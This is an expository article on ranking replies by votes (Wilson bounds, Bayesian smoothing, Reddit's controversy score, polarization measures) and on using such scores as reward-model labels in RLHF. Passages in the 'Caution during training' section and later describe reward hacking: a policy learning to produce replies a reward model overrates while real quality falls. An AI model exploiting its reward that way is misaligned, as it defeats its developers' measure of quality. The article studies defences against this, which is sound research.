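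Munroe's example compares a comment with 10 approvals and 1 disapproval to one with 40 and 20. Their net scores are 9 and 20, but their Wilson bounds are 0.62 and 0.54, so the first ranks higher. Munroe presents this as a forecast that by the time the first comment has 40 approvals, it will almost certainly have fewer than 20 disapprovals. If the forecast is wrong, the comment's high position will quickly bring it more votes, which will lower its rank.

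That correction works for comments ranked too high. But a comment ranked too low gets few readers and so few votes, which keeps it low. The blog post *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* makes this complaint and estimates that a comment with 85% approval needs about 25 votes before its score settles near the true value. Even that estimate seems optimistic, because at 25 votes the lower bound would be 0.66 with z = 1.96, and 0.74 with the smaller z that Reddit came to use.

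*The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) contains a rewritten copy of Reddit's sorting function. It uses the smaller z, 1.2816, which leaves 10% beyond each end of the interval instead of 2.5%. An earlier copy by amix (2013) uses z = 1.0 and takes the square root of the whole numerator, so its output isn't Wilson's bound.

With z = 1.28, A rises from 0.57 to 0.75 and E from 0.09 to 0.16, while the other three gain 0.03 or less. The order of the five stays the same, but replies with closer scores can swap places. A reply with 40 approvals and 10 disapprovals scores 0.67 under the wider margin, ahead of A, but 0.72 under the narrower one, behind A. A unanimous reply overtakes B after 10 votes instead of 19, and C after 2 instead of 4.

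Stack Overflow hesitated to follow Reddit. Its questions rarely drew more than 30 answers, it had far fewer votes than Reddit, and voters lost some reputation when they downvoted, which probably made downvotes rarer. It also worried that ranking an answer above one with a higher visible score would confuse users.

### The Bayesian objection

A lower bound is a pessimistic estimate of an item's approval. A's bound is 57%, but few people would guess that only 57% of voters will approve of it when the first five all did. The LessWrong post objects that the bound makes every item "guilty until proven innocent", whereas a smoothed share starts new items at the site's average. It also calls the choice of confidence level arbitrary. A developer can fit a and b to the site's voting record, but can't use that record to choose between a z of 1.28 and one of 1.96.

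The bound also has its own prior. The midpoint of Wilson's interval equals (U + z²/2) / (n + z²), which is a smoothed share with 1.92 imaginary approvals and 1.92 imaginary disapprovals when z = 1.96. This prior is the same on every site, regardless of how well liked the typical reply is. In the post's example of 5/0 against 40/10, the choice of prior can change which reply ranks higher. With 8 imaginary approvals and 2 imaginary disapprovals, 5/0 wins by 0.87 to 0.80. With 10 of each, which might suit a site where nearly every reply gets close to 50% approval, 40/10 wins by 0.71 to 0.60.

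Smoothed shares also help when one picks the highest-scoring reply from many. The reply with the highest raw share usually got there partly by luck, so its share tends to fall as more votes come in. If the prior is right, smoothing already corrects for this luck, and the winner's true share will on average equal its smoothed share, so no extra caution is needed for an accurate estimate.

Some commenters on the post thought the dispute mattered little in practice. One had ranked vendors by both Wilson's interval and a Bayesian one, the Jeffreys interval, and recalled no difference above about 10%. But that comparison was between two intervals, and the gap between a bound and a mean can be much larger, as with E's 0.09 and 0.75.

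Miller had a better answer. In his 2012 post he called his earlier rule a "hack" and derived a cautious score from the costs of ranking mistakes. Suppose it is L times as bad to place an item too high as to place it too low by the same amount. Raising the score X slightly adds a cost of L if the true share is below X, and saves a cost of 1 if it is above. The best X is where these balance:

L × P(p < X) = P(p > X), so P(p < X) = 1 / (1 + L).

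With L = 5, X is set so that the true share has a one-in-six chance of being below it. If a and b both start at 1, A gets 0.74, B 0.86, C 0.48, D 0.89 and E 0.26. With L = 1, X is the median, so it no longer errs on the low side.

This makes the confidence level a judgment about how many times worse it is to overrate a comment than to underrate it. A lower bound with a 10% chance of being too high corresponds roughly to L = 9, and one with a 2.5% chance to L = 39. Some asymmetry is reasonable for a ranked page, because a bad comment at the top wastes many readers' time, while placing a good comment further down does little harm if there are other good ones above it. A ratio of 39 is harder to justify.

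The argument is weaker for labels in a training set. If a developer wants the reward to predict how many people will approve, an underestimate is about as harmful as an overestimate, and the smoothed share is the natural choice. Wilson bounds would give lower labels to replies from quiet forums than to equally good replies from busy ones.

### Upper bounds and exploration

A site that wants to learn about new replies has a reason to sort by the upper bound instead. This ranks the five A, B, D, E, C. E moves from last place to fourth, almost level with D, because with only two votes it could still be excellent. C comes last because its thousand votes make a true share above 0.53 very unlikely.

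Ranking replies by their upper bound gives uncertain ones a chance to collect votes, which narrow their intervals. If a reply is bad, its upper bound soon falls and another reply is shown instead. Ranking by the lower bound favors replies that already have strong voting records, so the others may never get enough votes to be rated accurately.

Thompson sampling is a gentler method in which the site draws one value at random from each reply's Beta distribution and sorts the page by these draws. With starting values of a = b = 1, A would appear above D on about 47% of page loads, and E above D on about 3%. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* recommends this kind of exploration and cites a comparison in which Thompson sampling performed best.

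A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that some replies get no votes because they bore people. Their scores stay uncertain however often the site shows them, so they could fill the top of the page. The site would have to count readers as well as votes to spot them.

### When voters see earlier votes

The smoothed share and the Wilson bound both assume that voters judge independently, but on most forums voters can see the current score before they vote. A comment with a high score may attract more approvals because the score influences voters or because the comment is good, and observation alone can't separate the two.

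Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, separated them with a randomized experiment on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers changed the scores of randomly chosen comments by a single vote, up or down (Aral, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014), and compared them with comments they left alone.

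One planted approval made the next viewer 32% more likely to approve. The advantage accumulated, and comments with a planted approval ended with scores 25% higher on average. MIT News reports that they were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

A planted disapproval had no such lasting effect. It drew more disapprovals, but also more approvals from people who apparently wanted to correct it, and the two roughly cancelled out. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher who was not involved in the study, suggested that a general positive bias on the site might explain the asymmetry. Approvals snowballed on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

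At least part of the planted votes' effect was a change of opinion. The votes increased turnout, but they also changed the proportion of approvals within groups of users. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that the votes worked only by drawing in people who were already inclined to approve.

This harms the confidence bound in two ways. The first is bias. If an early approval raises later ones, the observed share is too high, and a larger number of votes makes the interval narrower around the wrong value. The second is that dependent votes contain less information than independent ones. Survey statisticians use a formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

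effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same reply beyond what its quality explains. Even a correlation of 0.01, chosen here for illustration, reduces D's thousand votes to about 91, and its lower bound from 0.88 to 0.82. With that correlation no number of votes is ever worth more than 100 independent ones.

Hiding scores until people have voted is the obvious remedy, and it has little downside. Thumbs on a chatbot's replies are less exposed to the problem because a user rating a private conversation normally doesn't see other people's ratings. The experiment therefore matters more for reward models trained on forum votes.

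### Caution during training

When Reddit ranks a comment too high, the comment gets more votes and sinks. A policy in training rarely gets this correction, because it writes new replies and only the reward model scores them. If the reward model overrates some kind of reply, the policy learns to write more of that kind, and the reward rises while quality falls (reward hacking). Overestimates affect training more than underestimates, because optimizing for the highest score favors overrated replies and passes over underrated ones. Caution is therefore better justified in policy training than in the labels.

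The cautious reward has the same form as a lower bound:

reward = estimated score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The uncertainty can't come from counting votes, as the new reply has none. One common source is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately, whose disagreement about a reply indicates how far to trust its score.

Developers can combine the ensemble's scores in several ways. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the minimum is −1. The mean minus half the variance is 0.6. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula,

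reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score and β controls the caution. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the ten scores above, which are far from normal, β = 1 gives 0.43 instead of 0.6.

The variance rule can subtract too much. Subtracting twice the variance would give the reply −1.8, lower than the score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default, with the multiplier tied to β, because small ensembles provide little information about the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. Reversing both minus signs in their formula gives an optimistic reward that rises with uncertainty, the counterpart of sorting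 by an upper bound.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much caution helps. They trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that the scores for a single reply still varied widely. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the average of the ten scores as the reward. They multiplied the penalty for drifting from the starting model by the variance of the ten scores, rather than subtracting that variance from the reward. This let the policy move freely toward replies on which the reward models agreed, but kept it close to the starting model on the others.

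They trained 80 policies with the variance-aware method and 80 in the ordinary way, then scored them all with a larger reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. Of the policies trained in the ordinary way, 29% ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of those trained with the variance-aware method. The average scores, 0.34 with the method and 0.31 without, were not significantly different.

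Other experiments did find higher quality. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and picked the answer with the highest reward. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers, because the larger pool contained more wrong answers that the reward model scored highly. They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from the reward. Unusual answers produce large errors, so their rewards fell the most. Accuracy at 512 answers rose to 81.1%.

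Exploration methods add the same kind of prediction error as a bonus for novelty. Yu and colleagues subtracted it instead, because no new feedback would correct the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, whose varied reasoning tasks are far from the mathematics they had trained on, the cautious reward reached 11.0% at 512 answers, compared with 1.7% for the reward model alone. But choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model reached 22.1%, so the penalty could not make up for such an unreliable reward.

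The reward model itself can also be trained to be cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give low scores to the replies it would select, while still fitting the human preference data. Picking summaries with this model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

However, the models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error common to all members can't be detected from their scores alone. If every model overrates long replies by the same amount, the error adds nothing to the variance, so the penalty doesn't correct it. Detecting such an error requires an outside check, such as fresh human judgments. The formula for correlated votes also applies here, so ten models whose errors have a correlation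 of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

### Uncertain votes and uncertain models

The Wilson bound and the ensemble penalty correct for different kinds of uncertainty. The bound allows for sampling uncertainty, which more votes on E would reduce. The penalty allows for the reward model's uncertainty about replies unlike those in its training data, which votes on similar replies would reduce. An ensemble's scores for E may vary little if E resembles thousands of well-judged replies, even when E itself has few votes. Its scores for an unusual reply may vary widely even after a thousand people have judged that reply.

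Disagreement among voters is a third issue, which some methods combine with the model's uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a reward model to output a range of scores for each reply and subtracted a penalty based on how much the ranges of different replies overlap. When they reversed a growing share of the preference labels in the training data, the model's uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the clear majority. Uncertainty was also higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions. The penalty therefore applies both to replies unfamiliar to the model and to replies people disagree about. C loses almost nothing under the Wilson bound but could lose a lot under this penalty, and more votes would not reduce the loss.

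Banerjee and colleagues did this deliberately in another experiment. They asked language models to score texts on behalf of a diverse population, and to widen the range if people were likely to disagree strongly. Their method then kept the policy closest to its starting point on the most divisive texts. That may be a reasonable approach to contested subjects, but it is a choice about values, and the word "uncertainty" can easily hide that. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies separate discounts for disagreement within the ensemble and variance in simulated human feedback. Each has a weight of 0.5, and a developer who wanted to be cautious about the model but neutral about divided opinion could set the second weight to zero.

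A developer can also apply caution twice, by using Wilson lower bounds as training labels and then using an ensemble to measure uncertainty. Every member of the ensemble learns from those labels to give low scores to the kinds of reply that few people voted on. Their agreement then makes a lack of votes look like well-established poor quality.

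## Measuring how divided the voters are

The scores so far can't pick out C, the reply that split a thousand people evenly. It ties with E on net score and approval share, and its Wilson bound of 0.47 is close to the 0.49 of a reply with eight approvals and two disapprovals. Finding replies like C requires a separate measure that rises when voters disagree.

### Reddit's controversy score

Reddit lets readers sort posts and comments by how controversial they are. Wang, Zhu and Yang (2023), in *ControversialQA*, give the formula from the site's published code:

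controversy score = (U + D)^(smaller count / larger count).

The base is the number of votes. The exponent measures how evenly they are split, from 0 when the vote is unanimous to 1 when it is tied.

| Reply | U/D | Exponent | Controversy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/0 | 0 | 0 (special case) |
| B | 90/10 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| C | 500/500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| D | 900/100 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| E | 1/1 | 1 | 2 |

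The formula alone would give A a score of 1, because any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1. But Reddit's database code, as reproduced in *Reddit Algorithm in Ruby* (blairanderson, 2014), returns 0 whenever either count is 0.

C scores far above the rest, including E. The score works badly for D, which has 100 objectors but scores almost the same as E, which has one. When a reply gets nine approvals for every disapproval, the exponent is so small that the number of votes hardly matters. Such a reply would need a billion votes to score 10, while a reply with five approvals and five disapprovals scores 10 with only ten votes.

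The score also falls quickly as the vote moves away from an even split. A thousand votes score 285 when split 550/450 and 100 when split 600/400, which is the same score as a hundred votes split 50/50. The score therefore works well for finding evenly matched arguments but poorly for finding objections from a minority, even a large one.

Reddit may no longer use this formula. When Hessel and Lee asked the company about its controversial ranking for *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019), it was unable to provide details. Reddit also adds noise to the vote figures it displays to make manipulation harder, so Hessel and Lee requested each post's approval percentage ten times and averaged the results.

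### The controversial flag

Reddit's code separately marks some comments as controversial. A comment gets this flag if it has at least seven votes and a ratio of upvotes and downvotes between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Controversial Information Spreads Faster and Further in Reddit* (Jasser, Scheinert and colleagues, 2020). The ratio must mean the approval share, because U/D is 1 for an evenly divided comment, which is outside that range.

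Of the five replies, only C gets the flag. E is just as evenly divided but has too few votes, and B and D have too much approval. The seven-vote minimum offers only weak protection against chance. If 80% of potential voters would approve of a comment, its first seven votes still have a 14% chance of splitting 4/3 or 3/4, which would get it flagged.

Researchers who needed labels for whole posts chose wider limits. *Topo Goes Political* (Arun, Velayutham and colleagues, 2025) compared approval shares with Reddit's own feeds and settled on 0.3 to 0.7 for controversial posts and 0.8 or more for uncontroversial ones. These limits matched the feeds for 98% of the posts in the pilot. About a tenth of the posts collected from Indian political forums were controversial by this rule. Hessel and Lee discarded posts with less than 50% approval, then took the quarter with the lowest approval in each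 of six communities. These averaged 66% to 72% approval, so a post can count as controversial even when two-thirds of voters approve of it.

They also found that the same subject can divide one community and not another. The phrase "my parents" was associated with controversy in a personal finance forum and with a lack of controversy in a relationships forum. A divided vote also doesn't always reflect a clash of values. In one thread that Jasser and colleagues studied, somebody was giving away a computer, and the flagged comments included some from people begging for it.

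### Variance and entropy

Statisticians have simpler measures of division. If an approval counts as 1 and a disapproval as 0, and p is the approval share, the variance of the votes is

p(1 − p).

The variance is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even one. Twice the variance is the probability that two randomly chosen voters disagree, which is 50% for C and 18% for D.

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict a random voter's verdict:

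−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy runs from 0 to 1 bit. Variance and entropy both rise as the approval rate p approaches one half, so they always rank replies in the same order, but entropy is more sensitive to small minorities. At 99% approval, variance is 4% of its maximum and entropy is 8% of its maximum.

| Reply | U/D | Variance | Entropy | Variance with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
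| A | 5/0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| B | 90/10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| C | 500/500 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | 900/100 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| E | 1/1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 |

Both measures ignore the number of votes, so E looks as divided as C. The remedy is the same as for the approval share. The last column starts from a prior of eight imaginary approvals and two imaginary disapprovals and gives the expected value of p(1 − p) after the vote. If a and b are the prior's parameters plus the real approvals and disapprovals, this is

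ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)).

E now falls well below C, because two votes are weak evidence of division. A rises above D, because five approvals in a row don't rule out that many people would object.

Like the earlier scores, these measures take no account of who disapproved, so D's minority objection makes no difference to them.

### Ordered ratings

With ratings from 1 to 5, people can differ by a little or a lot, and the measures no longer agree:

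| Percentage giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Variance | Entropy | Polarization index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2 | 2.3 | 46 |
| 25, 0, 50, 0, 25 | 2 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 1 | 1 | 54 |
| 50, 0, 50, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy ignores the order of the ratings, so it is the same for a split between 1 and 5 as for a split between 2 and 4. It is highest when people use all five ratings equally often.

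Variance reflects how far apart people are but not whether they cluster. Between the third row and the fourth, the people at 1 move to 2, the people at 5 move to 4, and the people at 3 split between 2 and 4. This empties the neutral middle and forms two camps, yet the variance falls from 2 to 1. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) rejects variance as a measure of polarization for this reason.

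The index in the last column comes from Koudenburg, Kiers and Kashima (2021), in *A New Opinion Polarization Index Developed by Integrating Expert Judgments*. They showed 60 researchers 15 distributions of opinion and asked how polarized each was, from 0 to 100. They then used regression to find the weights that best predicted the answers. The index considers every pair of people. *A Polarized Discourse* gives it as

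1.07 × % of pairs (2,4) + 1.35 × % of pairs (1,4) or (2,5) + 1.98 × % of pairs (1,5).

The index counts all other pairs as zero, so it ignores disagreement between people on the same side of neutral, or between a neutral person and anyone else. That may suit political opinions, but it is a poor fit for ratings of a reply. If half the readers give a reply 1 and half give it 3, they disagree about its quality, yet the index is 0. In practice, the index often tracks the standard deviation closely. *A Polarized Discourse* found a correlation of about 0.88 between them in each of its three studies.

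The measures also respond differently to small groups with extreme views. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, describe a population with 40% at one moderate position and 60% at another. If 1% of people move from the larger group to the nearby extreme, the variance rises. On a version of their own measure that squares the size of each group, polarization falls, because the new group is too small to offset the shrinking of the large one. A developer who wants to detect a few readers who strongly disapprove would prefer the variance.

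### Four uses in training

A controversy score can't serve as a reward because it doesn't distinguish approval from disapproval. A reply with 900 approvals and 100 disapprovals gets the same score as one with 100 approvals and 900 disapprovals. Unanimous approval and unanimous disapproval both score 0.

Rewarding a policy for a high score would teach it to start arguments. Jasser and colleagues found that threads with an early controversial comment grew larger and drew in more people, and suggested that someone trying to spread a message would benefit from adding controversy. Busy threads also have more comments that could be flagged as controversial, so a thread's size may partly explain the controversy in it. Reversing the sign is no better, since universal dislike would then receive the highest reward.

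Developers can still use a measure of division alongside a score that has a direction. In the table, v is the variance p(1 − p), and the last two columns apply each formula to C and D with a cutoff τ of 0.2, k = 4 and λ = 0.5:

| Use | Formula | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out | weight = 1 if v ≤ τ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reduce weight | weight = 1 / (1 + k × v) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Penalize | reward = mean − λ × variance | 0.38 | 0.86 |
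| Predict the distribution | P(each possible judgment) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 |

The weights in the first two rows multiply an item's loss when the developer fits the reward model, so they control how much C affects training but don't set C's reward. A reward model trained without C will still score replies like it, by extrapolating from replies that people agreed on. Only the third formula lowers the reward when voters are divided. All four formulas treat E like C unless the developer first smooths the votes.

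The penalty looks like the cautious reward for ensembles, but its variance describes disagreement among voters, which more data won't reduce. On plain votes it does less than one might expect. The mean is p, so the reward is

p − λp(1 − p).

With λ = 1, this simplifies to p², the probability that two randomly chosen voters both approve. For any λ between 0 and 1, the reward rises with p, so the penalty changes the gaps between rewards but not the ranking by approval share. When λ is above 1, extra approvals can lower the reward. At λ = 2, a reply that everybody dislikes gets 0, one with 25% approval gets −0.125, and C gets 0.

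The gaps do matter when a policy is trained to raise its average reward. Suppose every reply from one policy gets 60% approval, while half the replies from another get 90% and half get 30%. Both policies average 60% approval. With λ = 1, the first policy's average reward is 0.36 and the second's is 0.45, so a penalty meant to discourage division favors the policy with some widely disliked replies.

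On a five-point scale, the penalty can change the ranking because replies with the same mean can have different variances. With λ = 0.25, a reply that everyone rates 3 keeps a reward of 3, while one that half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5 drops to 2. The penalty can also lower a reply's reward when some raters raise their scores and none lower them. If a tenth of the first reply's raters changed their 3 to a 5, its mean would rise to 3.2 and its variance to 0.36, so with λ = 1 its reward would fall from 3 to 2.84.

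### How reward models handle contested pairs

A new reply has no votes, so a developer who wants to penalize division while training a policy needs a model that predicts how divided voters would be. Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that ordinary reward models don't predict this. They used two datasets of replies to real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies. Four annotators compared each pair, chose a reply and said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

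To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors. Length was a cause in 38% of the contested MultiPref pairs they labeled and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%. Refusals mattered mostly in MultiPref, where both replies refused, but in different ways, in 20% of contested pairs. Safety was another cause. For example, when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one reply listed some and the other said there were none. The categories are partly a matter of judgment, since the three researchers who did the labeling agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6).

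An ordinary reward model trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two replies in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. On contested pairs the average gap was 1.22, rising to 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. Training a policy on such scores would push it toward one side's favorite almost as strongly as toward a reply everyone preferred.

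Zhang and colleagues then trained models to predict the distribution of judgments. One gives each reply a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, as if every annotator drew a personal score from a normal distribution. The difference between the scores of replies A and B then has mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance

σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B),

where ρ allows for annotators judging similar replies alike. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted proportions of these labels to the actual ones.

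Suppose A's mean is half a point higher and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the model predicts that about half the annotators will call it a tie and the other half will slightly prefer A. If both are 1, it predicts that 24% will significantly prefer A and another 24% will prefer B. An ordinary reward model would output the same half-point gap in both cases.

To detect contested pairs, the researchers compared the gap between the means with the spread:

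|μ(A) − μ(B)| − λ(σ(A) + σ(B)).

A low value suggests that annotators will disagree. Their second model predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 and multiplies the probabilities of a 1 and a 5, so a reply counts as divisive if both are likely. Like the controversy score, these formulas measure division but don't measure which reply is better.

The table shows how often each model preferred the reply that annotators chose, and how well it detected strongly contested pairs. Detection is the probability that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random settled one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the Bradley-Terry models, a smaller gap between the two replies' scores counts as more contested.

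| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating | n/a | n/a | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Predicting the spread reduced accuracy little or not at all, which is a good reason to do it. But even the best model ranked a settled pair as more contested than a disputed one about 35% of the time, so a filter based on it would remove many pairs that nobody disputes.

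Forum answers at the extremes are easier to tell apart. Wang, Zhu and Yang collected the top-ranked answer and the most controversial one for nearly 10,000 questions from one Reddit forum. They trained several language models to pick out the controversial answer, and the best had an F1 score of 87 out of 100. Its score fell to 78 and 76 on two other forums, which fits Hessel and Lee's finding that controversy depends on the community. A search model that scored answers only by relevance ranked the controversial answer higher 52% of the time, which is about chance.

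### Dropping replies that judges dispute

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering during policy training. Each judge was a language model that rated replies from 1 to 5 using a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote eight replies to each prompt and learned from how each reply's reward compared with the average for the eight.

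The filter measures the gap between the judges' ratings as a fraction of the scale:

disagreement = (highest rating − lowest rating) / 4.

If this measure exceeds a cutoff τ, the reply's reward becomes the average reward of the undisputed replies in its group. Its reward then equals the group average, so training neither encourages nor discourages the reply. With τ = 0.30, the rule applies to any gap of more than 1.2 points.

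The researchers combined the filter with a form of reduced weight. A language model assigns a probability to each rating before it outputs one, and they used these probabilities to calculate each judge's average rating and variance. The judge's weight is then

1 / (1 + variance).

For example, a judge that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 has a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 has an average rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The weighted average of the two judges' ratings is 3.83, compared with a plain average of 3.5. This variance measures the uncertainty in one judge's rating, while the filter responds to differences between judges.

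On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the results were:

| Judges and method | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average with filter | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted average | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted average with filter | 0.364 |

Averaging two judges did worse than using the best one alone, but with the filter added, both pairs did better than the best single judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not significant over five training runs.

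It is unclear how much of this is due to the filter. On a subset of HealthBench, removing 5% of replies raised the Gemini and DeepSeek score from 0.314 to 0.330, but removing 2% lowered it to 0.273 and removing 9% lowered it to 0.301. There is no obvious reason why dropping only the most disputed 2% would lower the score so much. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern, and the published margins of error for HealthBench don't include them. In another test, GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and DeepSeek only identified disputes. The score was 34.2%, barely above the 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini without a filter.

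In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed a quarter of all replies, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those removed. In one case the rubric required the reply to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the reply argued that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. They disagreed because only DeepSeek had applied the rubric, not because they were expressing different values. Dropping the reply was better than giving it the average of about 3.5, which would have been too generous, but using DeepSeek's rating would have been better still. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could exclude cases in which only one judge correctly spots a safety problem.

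The experiment therefore provides little evidence about filtering disputes among people. Model judges are also poor at identifying where people disagree. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare replies from MultiPref, it picked a winner in 74% of the contested pairs and 73% of the settled ones.

### What filtering discards

Preference datasets often leave out pairs on which annotators disagree. The standard release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them. The main argument for filtering is that labels on contested pairs are unreliable. If 55% of people prefer reply A, a majority of five random annotators will still choose B 41% of the time, so a reward model that fits such labels learns mostly noise.

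That is a good argument against using the majority label, but a weaker one against using the pair at all. A near-even vote is evidence of how people in general would divide, and a soft label preserves this by recording the proportion instead of a winner. The case for removing a pair is strongest when annotators misread the task or overlooked a mistake. But Zhang and colleagues found errors in only a minority of the contested pairs, while more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

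Filtering also removes some kinds of comparisons more than others. In MultiPref, it would remove many comparisons between refusals, so the reward model would have to learn to judge refusals from the cases that annotators found easy. It would then score the hard cases by extending whatever pattern it had learned elsewhere, with no contested examples to correct it.

Filters based on a few votes don't reliably remove pairs that divide people. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs on which four annotators agree. One in eight pairs that split the population evenly will pass by chance, and the reward model will learn from them as if everybody agreed. The filter will also discard about a third of the pairs on which 90% of people prefer the same reply.

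Developers can take the small precaution of reading a sample of the contested items before removing any. They can often tell from the replies whether annotators made mistakes or wanted different things, which they can't tell from the vote counts. They can then fix unclear instructions, correct the errors and keep the remaining disagreements in the data.

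## Turning vote totals into training labels

Developers must turn votes on a disputed reply into labels before the votes can influence the reward model. They can compare two replies' totals and record only which reply won, or they can train a model to predict the totals themselves. The first method discards the size of the totals, which the second keeps.

### What a preference pair keeps

A preference pair records which reply scored higher, but not by how much. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as the logarithm forums use to damp large net scores, therefore gives the same labels. Forum size doesn't affect the labels either, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. Ten times as many voters in the same proportions would multiply every net score in a thread by ten without changing their order.

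The choice of scoring rule matters only when it changes the order. If replies A to E had all answered one question, they would form ten pairs:

| Rule | Order | Pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | D, B, A, then C and E tied | 9 |
| Approval share | A, then B and D tied, then C and E tied | 8 |
| Smoothed share, a = 8, b = 2 | D, B, A, E, C | 10 |
| Wilson lower bound | D, B, A, C, E | 10 |

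The net score, the smoothed share and the Wilson bound give the same labels for nine pairs and differ only on the pair C and E. A reward model trained on these pairs would be much the same under all three, even though D's scores are 800, 0.90 and 0.88. The approval share reverses two of the labels by ranking A above B and D.

Training a model directly on raw scores makes it prioritize viral comments over ordinary ones. In one Reddit thread, about why shower water feels different on the head and the body, three comments scored 6,018, 21 and 9. If the model learns to predict these scores by minimizing squared error, missing the top score by 1% adds about 25 times as much to the loss as predicting 9 for the comment that scored 21. Taking logarithms gives ordinary comments more weight. In base 2, the scores become 12.6, 4.4 and 3.2, so a 1% miss at the top is an error of only 0.014, while the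 other two comments are 1.2 apart.

The spacing between scores also matters when they are used as weights. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained language models to imitate human answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They weighted each answer in proportion to e^(λs), where s is its score after rescaling the scores for each prompt to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, if three answers score 3, 2 and 1, the middle one gets 21% of the weight. If they score 100, 2 and 1, the middle one gets 10%, although the order is the same.

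### Labels from forum votes

Askell and colleagues used forum votes to prepare models for later training. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters first on text prediction, then on preference pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, and finally on a smaller set of comparisons for the target task. The middle stage made large models noticeably more accurate when the final set had only 500 or 5,000 pairs.

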